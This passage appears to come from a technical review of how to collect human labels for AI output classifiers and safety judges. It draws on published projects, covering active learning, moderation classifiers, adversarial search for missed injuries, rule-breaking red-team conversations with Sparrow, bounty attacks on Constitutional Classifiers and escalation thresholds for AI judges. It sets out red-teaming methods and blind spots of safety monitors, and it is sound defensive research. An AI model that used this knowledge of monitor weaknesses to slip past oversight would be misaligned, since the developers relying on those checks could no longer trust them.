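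Stored labels preserve some of the difficulty of borderline outputs, but the original raters saw those outputs mixed in with easy ones. An active learner may send a physician 50 borderline doses in a row, and a tired or bored physician could make more mistakes than the stored labels contain. The hard cases may also take longer. Suppose active learning reduces the number of labels from 1,000 to 670, but a chosen answer takes four minutes to judge and a random one takes three. The physician then works for 2,680 minutes instead of 3,000, so 33% fewer labels take only 11% less time. A developer can check for both effects by timing each label and including some random answers, a few of them repeats, in every batch.

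## What projects that built output classifiers report

A replay needs a dataset in which people have already found the bad examples. A developer with a live chatbot has to find them first, and they are usually rare. If 0.1% of outputs are unacceptable, a random sample of 100,000 will include about 100 unacceptable ones on average, and a 95% chance of getting at least 100 requires a sample of about 117,000. Labeling 100,000 outputs at ten seconds each would take about 280 hours, and nearly all of the labels would be "acceptable".

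Rarity also makes raters' mistakes more harmful. Suppose 100 of 100,000 random outputs are unacceptable, and raters wrongly reject 1% of the acceptable ones. They will make 999 false rejections and at most 100 correct ones, so at least 90% of the "unacceptable" labels will be wrong. Raters may also make more mistakes when unacceptable outputs are rare. Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing User Safety*, describe a filter for offensive advertisements at Google, and say that raters struggle to stay focused and consistent when almost everything they see is harmless.

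Even a weak classifier greatly reduces the number of labels needed to find unacceptable outputs. Suppose 0.1% of outputs are unacceptable, and the classifier flags half of those and 2% of the acceptable ones. Out of 100,000 outputs, it flags 50 unacceptable and 1,998 acceptable ones, so 2.4% of the flagged outputs are unacceptable. Raters who see only flagged outputs need about 4,100 labels to collect 100 unacceptable ones, provided the developer can run the classifier on 200,000 outputs. But they never see the unacceptable outputs that the classifier missed, which may be failures of a different kind.

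### OpenAI's moderation classifier

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI used this approach for the classifier behind its moderation service. The classifier scores a text on eight categories, including self-harm, harassment and violence. In a sample of users' prompts, 0.04% included self-harm and 0.017% included hateful threats. At those rates, finding 100 examples by random sampling would take about 250,000 labels for self-harm and 590,000 for hateful threats.

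In each round, the developers draw a large random sample of production traffic, mask personal information and score the texts with the current classifier. They then send raters three sets of texts: a random selection from the whole sample, a random selection from the texts that score above a threshold in some category, and the texts whose scores are closest to 0.5. To limit how much any common type of text can dominate, they weight groups of texts by the square root of their size, so a group 100 times as large as another gets only ten times the weight.

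Only choosing the texts near 0.5 is uncertainty sampling in the usual sense. The texts above the threshold include many that the classifier already classifies with fairly high confidence, but they probably contain most of the undesired content.

Markov and colleagues compared this mixture with purely random selection. Both versions started with 6,000 labelled texts from public sources. In each of three rounds, they selected about 2,000 texts from 500,000 for each version and had them labelled. The last two columns of the table show the reported shares multiplied by 6,000, the approximate number of new labels in each version.

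| Category | Share, random | Share, chosen | Ratio | Found at random | Found by choosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 | 89 | 1,532 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11.7 | 33 | 385 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 20.7 | 29 | 595 |
| Hateful content | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18.2 | 10 | 185 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 | 5 | 111 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 | 2 | 40 |

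The highest ratio, 22, is based on about two random texts. One more text would have lowered it to about 13, and one fewer would have raised it to about 40. The ratios for the more common categories are more reliable, and all of them are above ten.

Finding more undesired texts is useful only if it improves the classifier. Markov and colleagues report improvements of up to ten times over random sampling in rare categories, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. This is the average share of flagged texts that are truly undesired, taken over thresholds that catch anywhere from a few of the undesired texts to all of them. A perfect classifier scores 1, so a tenfold improvement is possible only from a score of 0.1 or lower. The classifier trained on the random sample had therefore barely learned the category, which isn't surprising if it was trained on five examples.

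They measured this on about 5,500 production texts. A random sample of that size would contain about two prompts about self-harm and one hateful threat, so either the sample included more of these rare cases than ordinary traffic does, or the scores for the rarest categories depend on very few texts.

Still, this is the cleanest test of selection in any of these projects, because both versions used the same model and the same number of labels. It tests the mixture as a whole, so it doesn't show whether the uncertain texts or the high-scoring ones helped more.

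The full project needed far more than 6,000 labels. In a later experiment, Markov and colleagues trained on about 90,000 public texts, then added 69,000 synthetic ones and finally 60,000 labelled texts from production. The score for self-harm was 0.063 with public texts alone, 0.086 with the synthetic ones added and 0.621 with the production texts added. For hateful threats, the score rose from 0.393 to 0.570 and then 0.851. Labels from the system's own traffic evidently helped more with self-harm than a larger number from elsewhere.

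Some subcategories still had very few undesired examples after several rounds of active learning, so the developers showed a language model the examples they had, asked it to write more, and sent the results to raters. They also tried adding twice as many synthetic texts as labelled ones, without checking each label, and the classifier got worse.

Part of the raters' work went into checking labels. For each category, OpenAI's auditors checked ten texts that raters had labelled undesired and ten that the classifier scored above 50%. They did not choose texts at random, because almost all would then be harmless and raters and auditors would rarely disagree. The developers also split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and used it to check the labels in the other. They audited some of the disagreements, and if more than 30% of those labels were wrong, raters labelled all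 the disputed texts again.

This classifier was a small model from an earlier period that had to learn each category from labelled texts, and its developers found existing public datasets a poor fit. In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that apply a developer's written policy, so a developer today can have a usable first classifier before collecting any labels.

### Google's advertising classifiers

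The Google project with the largest claimed reduction in labels started from such a model. In *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, Krause and Chang (2025) describe a way to train classifiers of unsafe advertisements, such as clickbait.

1. A language model reads a description of clickbait and labels a large set of ads, with many mistakes.
2. The developers group the ads labelled "clickbait" into clusters of similar ads, and do the same for those labelled "benign".
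3. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, they find the most similar pairs of ads with opposite labels.
4. Experts label these pairs. If there are too many, the developers prefer pairs that cover more of the space of ads.
5. The developers fine-tune the model on some of the experts' labels, test it on the rest, and start again with the new model.

Krause and Chang stop when the model agrees with the experts as well as the experts agree with each other, or when it stops improving. In their experiments, the model always stopped improving before it agreed with the experts that well.

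They tested two models on an easier task and a harder one. The baseline models trained on about 100,000 crowd labels per task, about 95% of them "benign". The others trained on 250 to 450 expert labels, about 40% of them positive. The table gives each model's agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa.

| | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 0.81 | 0.78 |
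| Crowd raters with experts | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 3.25-billion-parameter model, crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 3.25-billion-parameter model, chosen expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| 1.8-billion-parameter model, crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 1.8-billion-parameter model, chosen expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The larger model improved by 55% to 65% with 220 to 400 times fewer labels. The smaller model did equally well with far fewer labels. Krause and Chang attribute the 10,000-fold reduction in their title to larger models in production, but they give no results for those models.

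The saving in human work is smaller than the saving in training examples, because two experts rated each ad and the developers needed another 150 to 250 ads per task for evaluation. The total was roughly 800 expert judgements for the harder task and 1,300 for the easier one, so the number of judgements fell by a factor of about 80 to 125. An expert's judgement also presumably costs more than a crowd worker's.

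The experiment changed both the choice of ads and the people who labelled them. To separate the two effects, Krause and Chang would have needed a model trained on a few hundred random ads labelled by experts, and another trained on the chosen ads labelled by the crowd. At the crowd data's rate of 5%, 400 random ads would have included only about 20 positive examples, compared with about 160 in the chosen set. Choosing the ads therefore probably helped, but we don't know by how much.

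We can roughly estimate how much random mistakes by the crowd could explain. If both groups called about 40% of the chosen ads positive, the kappas imply that crowd raters contradicted the experts on about 20% of them in the easier task and 28% in the harder one. If the experts were right and the crowd's mistakes were random, the standard bound for passive learning would require about three to five times as many labels, far short of 220 times.

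The rest of the reduction may come from choosing the ads, but there are two other possible explanations. The crowd raters may have consistently applied a different standard from the experts, in which case no number of their labels would have trained the model to match the experts. The baseline may also have had far more labels than it could use. Krause and Chang don't show how well the model did with 1,000 or 10,000 crowd labels. If its performance had already levelled off by then, most of the 100,000 were unnecessary under any method.

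The test also seems to have favoured the models trained on expert labels. Krause and Chang split the experts' labels at random between training and evaluation, so these models were tested on the same kind of borderline ad they were trained on, labelled by the same group of people. The results are weak evidence of accuracy on ordinary ads. The best models still agreed with the experts slightly less than the crowd raters did, at 0.56 against 0.59 and 0.38 against 0.41.

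Krause and Chang add that experts' labels need a kappa above 0.8 to reliably outperform crowd labels. By that standard, choosing outputs well isn't enough when the experts disagree. The physicians in HealthBench had a kappa of about 0.37, though on a different mix of cases.

Kumar and colleagues studied a related problem, ads that are offensive only in combination with a particular search, such as an ad for a "night out dress" shown to someone who searched for graduation dresses for an 8-year-old. The finished filter blocks about one offer in 10,000. If that is close to the true rate of offensive pairs, finding 100 of them by random sampling would take about a million labels.

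They started with ads that people had labelled offensive and linked each one to others with similar images and landing pages. They then spread the "offensive" label along these links and used the ads that received enough of it to find borderline pairs for raters. They trained a large "teacher" model on several thousand of these human-labelled pairs. The teacher labelled millions more pairs, and they trained a small "student" model, fast enough for live traffic, only on the teacher's labels.

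In a live test, the student reduced the number of offensive pairs shown to users by more than 80%, with the same rate of false blocks as the previous filter, a shallow model trained only on human labels. The new filter had a different architecture, a teacher, the spreading method and millions of machine labels. Kumar and colleagues report no run that changes only one of these, so we can't tell how much the choice of pairs contributed.

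A language model was also the judge in the live test. Kumar and colleagues checked it on difficult cases where it disagreed with experts, and a panel of other experts agreed with the model more often than with the first experts. This is good evidence that it was a competent judge. But the judge, like the teacher, was a version of Google's Gemini. The developers gave the judge a different architecture from the teacher's to reduce shared blind spots, but they did not report how well that worked.

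### From advertisements to chatbot answers

The differences between ads and chatbot answers affect which of these methods a developer can copy. Advertisers run many near-identical ads, so one verdict can cover a whole group. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Fuxman, Chia and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that clusters similar ads, has a language model review one ad from each cluster, and applies the decision to the others. A chatbot's medical answer that recommends 50 mg may be almost identical to one that recommends 5 mg, and a verdict copied from one to the other could be dangerously wrong.

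Krause and Chang's method suits that example better because it looks for similar items with opposite labels. If the first model accepts the 5 mg answer and rejects the 50 mg one, a physician sees both. But if it accepts both, the method never selects the pair, which is the same problem as when a classifier is confidently wrong.

Kumar and colleagues' task is closer to judging a chatbot, because the label depends on what the user asked. But their method of spreading labels to similar ads, if applied to chatbot answers, would find answers that resemble known failures and miss new kinds of failure.

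A chatbot's answers also change if the developer trains it against the classifier. Advertisers may adapt to a filter too, but usually not by making millions of small adjustments to get a better score from it. The arithmetic of rare outputs is the same for chatbots, and a rough first model can still be used to decide what experts should look at.

### Redwood's search for missed injuries

Developers can also ask people to look for the classifier's mistakes, as in the theorems on search queries. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tried this at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. A language model trained on fan fiction added one sentence to a story, and their classifier had to reject the sentence if it introduced an injury to a character.

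More than 100 people contributed labels, but 25 of them provided over 95%. The first training set had 166,210 snippets, each consisting of three sentences and a continuation. Only 2.4% of random snippets contained injuries, so Ziegler and colleagues used word lists to find snippets that were more likely to contain them. For example, "sliced" is a good sign of an injury if the text nearby mentions a sword and doesn't mention bread. This raised the share of training snippets with injuries to 10%.

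Contractors then looked for text that described an injury but that the classifier accepted. They worked first by hand and later with software that suggested changes. A language model also paraphrased some of the examples they found. The final training data included 1,492 snippets written by hand, 12,514 paraphrases and 4,904 snippets written with the software.

Contractors found mistakes much faster by searching for them than they would have by labeling random snippets. The first classifier missed two injuries in a random test set of 100,033 snippets, or about one per 50,000 labels. At ten seconds per label, which is a guess, finding one this way would take about 140 hours. A contractor searching for one took 20 minutes on average, or 13 with the software. However, contractors could write text that the story model would almost never produce, so the mistakes they found might not occur in use.

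To test what the classifier learned from the added examples, Ziegler and colleagues removed one ordinary snippet for each extra example, so every version trained on 166,210 snippets. The test set contained 2,447 injuries.

| Training data | Injuries missed | Harmless snippets rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary snippets only | 2 | 25.5% |
| With handwritten examples | 3 | 27.0% |
| With paraphrases as well | 2 | 27.8% |
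| With software-assisted examples as well | 2 | 24.5% |

The searched examples made no measurable difference on ordinary text, but there were only two misses without them, so the test could show almost no improvement. The classifiers missed so few partly because they rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets. This did little damage because the story model could write another sentence. A medical chatbot that rejected a quarter of its good answers would also have to write replacements, and for some questions none might pass.

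The extra training did make new mistakes harder to find. The average time to find one rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the software and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. This could mean that the classifier had fewer weaknesses, or that it had learned to recognise the kind of text these contractors wrote. The second explanation has some support, because researchers on Ziegler's team used different approaches and found more blatant injuries that the classifier still accepted.

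Examples found by searching were also harder to label. Two raters disagreed on 0.39% of the ordinary test snippets and on 10.2% of the searched ones. Contractors were supposed to submit a text only if they believed it described an injury, but only 46% of the handwritten training examples and 62% of the software-assisted ones were labeled injurious in the end. Many apparent mistakes were probably too borderline to count. A developer who pays people to find mistakes should therefore budget for several more labels on each one.

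The ordinary data was much cleaner than most data on AI outputs. A disagreement rate of 0.39%, with injuries in 2.4% of snippets, implies a kappa of about 0.92. Ziegler and colleagues chose injuries partly because ordinary people could recognise them, and they gave a precise definition: harm at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Even so, the whole project used about 393,000 labelled snippets, more than half of them for validation and testing.

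### Sparrow's rules

DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow had 23 rules, such as not to offer financial advice or claim to have feelings. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) gave each participant one rule and asked them to try to get the chatbot to break it in conversation. The participants then labelled their conversations, and the researchers trained a classifier to predict whether the chatbot had broken a given rule in a given conversation.

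Glaese and colleagues compared two ways of searching. In 538 conversations, participants tried to get the chatbot to break a specific rule, and in another 540 they tried to get it to say anything harmful. The researchers didn't compare either method with random sampling. They said that the chatbot they started from rarely produced harmful language unless users provoked it, so random conversations would have given them few examples.

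People who were given a specific rule were more likely to get the chatbot to break it than people who were given general instructions. The difference was especially large for financial advice, which few people seemed to think of on their own, although the general instructions listed it as an example. The general search was still useful, because at least 19 of its conversations revealed harms that none of the specific rules covered.

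Specific questions also made raters more consistent. Glaese and colleagues had raters judge each harm rule separately, then combined the answers to determine whether the AI had broken any of them. Agreement on Krippendorff's alpha was 0.53, compared with 0.37 when raters judged the same conversations by a single general rule against harm. The improvement is substantial, though 0.53 is still modest.

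They then trained two classifiers on 70% of the 538 rule-specific conversations (about 377) and tested them on the other 161. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a conversation with a broken rule gets a higher score than one without.

| Classifier | Half the training data | All the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Judges each rule separately | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Gives one overall safety verdict | 0.69 | 0.77 |

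The classifier that judged rules separately did better with half the data than the other did with all of it. So recording which rule the chatbot broke may more than halve the number of conversations a developer needs. But the two classifiers were also trained differently. The first learned to answer "yes" or "no" to a written question about the rule, while the second had a new output layer added to the language model. The first classifier may have learned from the rule's wording much of what the second had to learn from labels. With only 161 test conversations, some of the difference could also be due to chance.

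A count of conversations also understates the work. For the comparison, two raters judged each conversation on every rule, so with ten rules, for example, 538 conversations would take 10,760 judgements. Ordinarily, Glaese and colleagues asked for a judgement on only one rule per conversation.

As the chatbot improved, failures became harder to collect. Participants who tried to make the finished Sparrow break a rule succeeded 8% of the time, so collecting 100 violations would take about 1,250 conversations, each conducted by a person. Glaese and colleagues deliberately collected less data for some rules to protect raters from distressing material. These included the rules on stereotypes, insults, and medical and legal advice, which the chatbot didn't break any less often after training. The researchers suspect that having less data was partly responsible, but also point out that Sparrow often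 found web pages that supported the bad answers.

### What the comparisons leave open

The table lists what each project compared and what changed apart from the way people or the classifier chose the examples.

| Project | Comparison | Other differences |
|---|---|---|
| Markov and colleagues | Chosen and random texts, about 6,000 new labels each | None reported |
| Krause and Chang | 250 to 450 expert labels and 100,000 crowd labels | Raters and number of labels |
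| Kumar and colleagues | New filter and previous filter | Model, training method and machine labels |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Training with and without searched examples | None in the amount of training data |
| Glaese and colleagues | Separate rules and one overall verdict | Training method |

Only Markov and colleagues compared labeling selected outputs with labeling the same number of random ones. Their categories were so rare that random sampling found almost no examples, so they had reason to expect a large effect from selection. If 10% of a chatbot's answers were unacceptable, a random sample of 2,000 would include about 200 unacceptable ones, and selection could increase that number at most tenfold.

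None of the projects reports how many labels on randomly chosen examples would have produced an equally good classifier. Markov and colleagues stopped both versions after three rounds, when the random one was still behind, so their result is a gain in accuracy for a fixed number of labels. Measuring how many labels were saved would require a longer random run, which might need hundreds of thousands of labels in the rarest categories. A company is unlikely to pay for those labels just to make that measurement.

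Outsiders can check little of what these projects report. OpenAI withheld its production test data for privacy and legal reasons, and released a labelled set of public texts instead. Ziegler and colleagues published their classifiers and the examples they found by searching, so other researchers can test whether a newer model still makes the same mistakes. Krause and Chang published neither the data behind their 10,000-fold figure nor a description of the comparison it comes from.

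Companies also decide which projects to write about. A team that chose which examples to label and did no better than with random ones would have little reason to publish, so the published gains are probably larger than a typical developer should expect. The failures in replayed experiments help correct for this bias.

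## Using AI judges and keeping people for the hard cases

A current language model can judge a text from a written description of what is unacceptable, without labelled examples. In HealthBench, GPT-4.1's verdicts matched physicians' verdicts about as closely as physicians' verdicts matched one another's. A developer who starts with such a judge still needs human labels to correct it and to find out when to trust it, but not to train a classifier from scratch.

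Finding out when to trust a judge can take far fewer labels than training one. If the judge outputs a confidence score with each verdict, the developer only has to choose the score above which to accept the verdict. This threshold rule has d = 1, while a linear rule on the text of an answer can have a d in the thousands.

Developers use such models in three ways. A model can apply a written policy to every output, with no training labels. It can label a large pool of outputs to train a smaller, cheaper classifier. Or it can judge the outputs it is confident about and pass the rest to a person, which is called escalation.

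### Applying a written policy

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models take a policy and a text, and return a verdict with the reasoning behind it. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) contrasts this with an ordinary classifier, which isn't given the policy and has to infer it from thousands of examples. If the recommended dose of a drug changes, a developer who uses a written policy can edit one sentence instead of correcting the labels and retraining a classifier.

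People still write the policy, and human judgements also went into training. OpenAI trained its internal version, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding it when its verdict under a policy matched the correct judgement from human experts. A developer who needs no labels of their own still relies on these expert judgements, and OpenAI doesn't report how many it used.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports the measured accuracy. The first column comes from an internal test in which the model had to match the reference labels on several policies at once. The other columns come from the public texts released with OpenAI's earlier classifier and from ToxicChat, a set of questions that users asked an open-source chatbot. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged texts that deserved a flag) and recall (the share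 of texts deserving a flag that got one).

| Model | All policies right | F1, OpenAI's public texts | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The model's accuracy on each policy is higher than 46.3%, because one mistake on any policy makes the whole answer count as wrong. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, but if mistakes were independent, the model would be right on each policy about 86% of the time with five policies and about 93% with ten.

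The extra training raised the larger model's score by 14 points on the internal test but by less than 3 on the public ones. The internal test's policies may resemble those used in training. If so, a developer with an unusual policy should expect a gain closer to those on the public tests.

OpenAI states that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and recommends considering such a classifier for more complex risks. Having a model read a policy for every text is also slow and takes a lot of compute. In some recent launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of OpenAI's total compute. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers choose which texts OpenAI's Safety Reasoner reviews. Safety Reasoner never sees the harmful texts they miss, so OpenAI tunes them to catch as many as possible.

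A written policy also makes the labels depend on the judgement of the few people who write it. If they write down an outdated dose, the model will apply it to every answer, as if every rater had made the same mistake. If the policy leaves open a question such as whether an answer must recommend seeing a doctor, the model may settle it the same way each time, which hides the disagreement that several physicians would have shown.

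### Letting a model supply the labelled examples

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers use a written policy to produce training data. They block dangerous information, for example about chemical weapons, in what users ask a chatbot and in what it answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the process:

1. People write a constitution, which lists permitted and restricted kinds of content. Explaining the properties of household chemicals is permitted, for example, and helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is not.
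2. A language model writes questions across all these categories, with both harmful and harmless answers.
3. Automated steps remove refusals and add variety through translation and paraphrase.
4. The developers fine-tune a language model on the result, together with a pool of harmless texts from outside contractors.

Each generated text gets its label from the instruction that produced it, so no rater has to judge it. Angluin's worry that a program couldn't generate realistic cases mostly no longer applies. The new worry is that the model may write a harmless answer when told to write a harmful one, which makes the label wrong.

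The answer classifier estimates after every token (a word or part of a word) how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate gets too high. In training, the label of the whole answer is the target at every token, so one label provides many training signals, though they all repeat the same judgement.

Most of the human work that Sharma and colleagues report went into testing. They invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a method that worked across ten forbidden questions. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying, which would be enough time for about 1.7 million labels at ten seconds each. Nobody got the prototype to answer all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives.

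The prototype refused far too many ordinary requests, so the team trained a new version. In automated tests, the guarded chatbot refused more than 95% of attacks it hadn't seen in training, compared with 14% without the classifiers. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 3,800 per million requests, and computing costs rose by 23.7%. People spent thousands of hours testing the prototype, not the new version with the low refusal rate. Language models also wrote the marking schemes for the automated tests, so a blind spot in the training data could recur in the tests.

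*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) replaces part of this system with linear probes, which are linear rules on the numbers a language model computes internally as it reads or writes. On a stored set of attacks, probes were about as robust as fine-tuned classifiers when each was set to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Probes add almost no computation to running the model. A probe that reads all 46 layers of one open model, with 4,096 numbers per layer, has 188,416 inputs. By the passive formula d/ε, learning such a rule to an error of 1% takes about 19 million labels. That formula is pessimistic, but it shows why a model that can produce labelled text in bulk is useful.

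*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a classifier of users' prompts, finalizes its constitution before generating any examples. The constitution includes legitimate contexts, such as journalism and victim support, which a model uses to write harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones in topic and vocabulary but differ in intent. The model can write similar items with opposite labels as needed, whereas Google's advertising team searched its pool for them.

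A model can also label existing texts instead of writing new ones, which is usually called pre-labelling. Xia and colleagues describe it as far cheaper than human annotation, and list hybrid methods that send some items to people or have people verify the model's labels. But a classifier trained on a model's labels can behave differently from one trained on a person's, even when its flags look equally good. In Chou and Chou's experiment with product names, the coffee classifier trained on Gemini's labels was almost as precise as the one trained on a person's, but it flagged only 2,535 products. An estimated 2,400 or so of those flags were correct, compared with about 4,200 for the classifier trained on a person's labels.

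The small classifier can also inherit the larger model's mistakes. *Marginal utility, matrix factorization, and the Key-Value (KV) cache* (2026) tested this on geological documents, using a small image classifier trained on a larger model's labels. The published counts imply that experts had labelled 50 test documents, of which the larger model got 9 wrong and the small one 12. Both models got the same 7 documents wrong, compared with about 2 if their mistakes had been independent. Most of the mistakes were on base maps, where the larger model recognised 9 of 17 and the small one 8. A few dozen expert labels on base maps might fix this, but more labels from the larger model probably wouldn't.

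The small classifier agreed with the experts more often when it was confident. It agreed on 16 of the 17 documents where its confidence was at least 90%, and on 22 of the other 33. A developer might accept the confident verdicts and have people check the rest. But one mistake in 17 is weak evidence that the confident verdicts are reliable, because a classifier with a true error rate of 25% would still make at most one mistake in 17 documents about 5% of the time.

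### Choosing the cut-off for confidence

The simplest form of escalation passes outputs from one model to another. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a cascade that starts with a probe that needs little compute and has two thresholds. The probe decides cases that score below the lower threshold or above the upper one, and a classifier that needs more compute decides the cases in between. Moving the thresholds apart increases the compute used, because more cases go to the second classifier.

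To know how often the accepted verdicts match people's, a developer needs some human labels. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, turn about 500 of them into a guarantee. Their judge compares two texts and reports a confidence c(x) for each pair x. They look for a cut-off λ such that

P(judge agrees with people | c(x) ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α,

and the procedure must succeed with probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of labelled pairs. Where several people have judged a pair, "people" means their majority.

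The procedure starts with a very high cut-off and lowers it step by step. At each step, it counts the disagreements among the labelled pairs above the cut-off and calculates the highest plausible true disagreement rate. It stops before this upper limit exceeds α. Suppose α and δ are both 10%. At a high cut-off, the judge decides 100 of the 500 pairs and disagrees with people on 5. The upper limit is 9.1%, so the procedure continues. At a lower cut-off, the judge decides 200 pairs and disagrees on 15. The observed rate is 7.5%, but the upper limit is 10.5%, so this cut-off is too low.

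The number of labels needed depends on the target disagreement rate, not on the size of the judge. With δ at 10%, even for a judge that never disagrees, it takes 22 labelled pairs above the cut-off to show that the disagreement rate is below 10%, and 230 to show that it is below 1%.

The guarantee holds even if the confidence measure is poor, but the judge can then decide only a few pairs. Jung and colleagues found that GPT-4's own probabilities were too high, so they prompted the model several times, each time with a few examples of one person's choices, and averaged the results. Confidence is low when these simulated people disagree. On one dataset, this method cut the average gap between confidence and actual agreement from 21.7 percentage points to 9.5.

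They then arranged three judges from cheapest to most expensive, ending with GPT-4, and had each pass the pairs it was unsure about to the next. On Reddit summaries, with a target of 90% agreement, the judges decided 55.7% of the pairs and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random repetitions. GPT-4 alone, using the lowest cut-off with observed disagreement under 10%, decided 57.7% of the pairs but met the target in fewer than half of the repetitions. The safety margin therefore seems well worth the slightly lower coverage.

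On chatbot conversations, with a target of 85% agreement with people, the judges decided 63.2% of the pairs. GPT-4 without a cut-off agreed with people on about 78%. Jung and colleagues give judging a million pairs as a motivating example, and at this coverage 368,000 of them would remain undecided. If people have to judge those, the 500 calibration labels add very little to the work. Newer judges would probably decide more pairs.

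### Asking about outputs outside known territory

*Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Proutiere and colleagues, 2025) uses the positions of earlier labelled outputs, rather than a confidence score, to decide when to ask an expert. Outputs arrive one at a time, each described by d numbers. For each output, the learner either asks the expert or guesses the label, and it gets no feedback when it guesses.

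If each output is described by two numbers, we can draw the rule on a sheet of paper. Each labelled answer is a pin, green if the physician accepted it and red if she rejected it. One rubber band goes around all the green pins and another around all the red ones. The area inside each band is the convex hull of its pins. The learner accepts a new answer that lands inside the green band, rejects one inside the red band, and asks the physician about any other. Each answer she labels becomes a new pin, and the band of that colour stretches to include it.

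Suppose the green pins are at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). The learner accepts an answer at (1, 1) because it lies inside the triangle, but sends one at (3, 3) to the physician because it lies outside. If the physician accepts it, the band expands to include (3, 3), and the learner can accept a later answer at (2, 2.5), which was outside the original triangle.

The rule never makes a mistake if the physician is always right and each label's region is convex, meaning that a straight line between two answers with the same label passes only through answers with that label. With two labels, this requires a straight boundary between them. The chatbot that errs for one range of ages breaks this assumption. If the physician accepts answers about patients aged 20 and 80, the green band covers every age in between, including the ages where the chatbot errs.

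In one dimension, with T outputs and N labels, the expected number of questions is at most 2N · ln(T + 1), which is about 55 for a million outputs and two labels. In d dimensions, the number of questions is guaranteed to grow no faster than (log T)^d. Réveillard and colleagues say this bound is most informative once T exceeds a number that is exponential in d, because the hulls contain almost nothing until then.

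To see why, suppose the d numbers vary independently, each with a normal distribution. A typical output lies about √d standard deviations from the centre. A hull can contain it only if some labelled output lies at least as far out in the same direction. But in any one direction the outputs follow a normal distribution, so very few lie that far out.

| Numbers per output, d | Distance of a typical output from the centre | Random outputs for each one that far out in a given direction |
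|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 standard deviations | 13 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1,300 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 260,000 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 1.3 trillion |

The last column grows roughly like e^(d/2). For the 3,072 numbers per case in the HealthBench analysis, it would exceed 10^600. The rule would still be correct but would send almost every answer to the physician. Real answers may vary in far fewer than 3,072 directions, which would help, but the theorem doesn't assume this.

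Réveillard and colleagues offer a looser version for this situation. The learner guesses when the output's distance to the nearest hull is at most τ times its distance to any other hull. With τ = 0.5, it guesses that an output 1 unit from the green band and 4 from the red one is acceptable. Setting τ to 0 gives the original rule, and at τ = 1 the learner stops asking once it has seen every label. The looser version can guess wrong, and there is no proven limit on its losses.

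It had lower losses than three alternatives at sorting questions from Quora into 1,103 groups. Each method with an adjustable threshold used the value that worked best on the data, which a developer couldn't know in advance. The scoring gave 1 point for a correct guess, −1 for asking and −10 for a wrong guess. Guessing therefore scored better on average than asking whenever the chance of a mistake was below 18%, a cutoff few developers would accept for medical doses.

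### Correcting the judge while it works

With a fixed judge and a fixed cut-off, the developer learns nothing from the escalated outputs. *Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, CARE, that uses each human answer as the decision on that output, as training data and as a check on the judge.

CARE first models where the AI and people differ, using a Gaussian process. This assumes that similar inputs have similar values, and it becomes more certain near the cases people have labelled. If a physician corrects a verdict on a child's dose, the correction also shifts the verdicts on similar answers.

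CARE sets the cut-off using the corrected judge's confidence in its past mistakes. Each past labelled output gets a score of zero if the judge was right and a score equal to the judge's confidence if it was wrong. Suppose the developer tolerates an error of 10% and has 100 labelled outputs, 20 of which the judge got wrong. CARE aims for half the tolerated error, or 5%, because it uses the same labels for training and checking. It therefore sets the cut-off so that the judge's confidence was higher in only 5 of the 20 mistakes. If the judge was 99% confident in all its mistakes, the cut-off rises to 99% and more outputs go to people, so the guarantee doesn't require the judge's confidence to be accurate.

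The full CARE method scores each labelled output with a version of the judge that didn't train on it, so that the check is fair. It also weights the past labels, because outputs chosen for review aren't a random sample. Zhang and colleagues prove that, at every step, the probability of a wrong final decision is at most the tolerated error ε. This guarantee holds for any AI model, even as the judge changes, but it requires outputs to come independently from one fixed source.

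The experiment most relevant to output classifiers used HateBench, a set of texts that language models wrote and people labelled as hateful or not. Zhang and colleagues ran CARE on 7,054 of these texts with eight existing detectors. The table shows the results for one detector, Perspective, which was wrong on 20.9% of the texts by itself. The last column divides the errors by the share of texts the AI decided.

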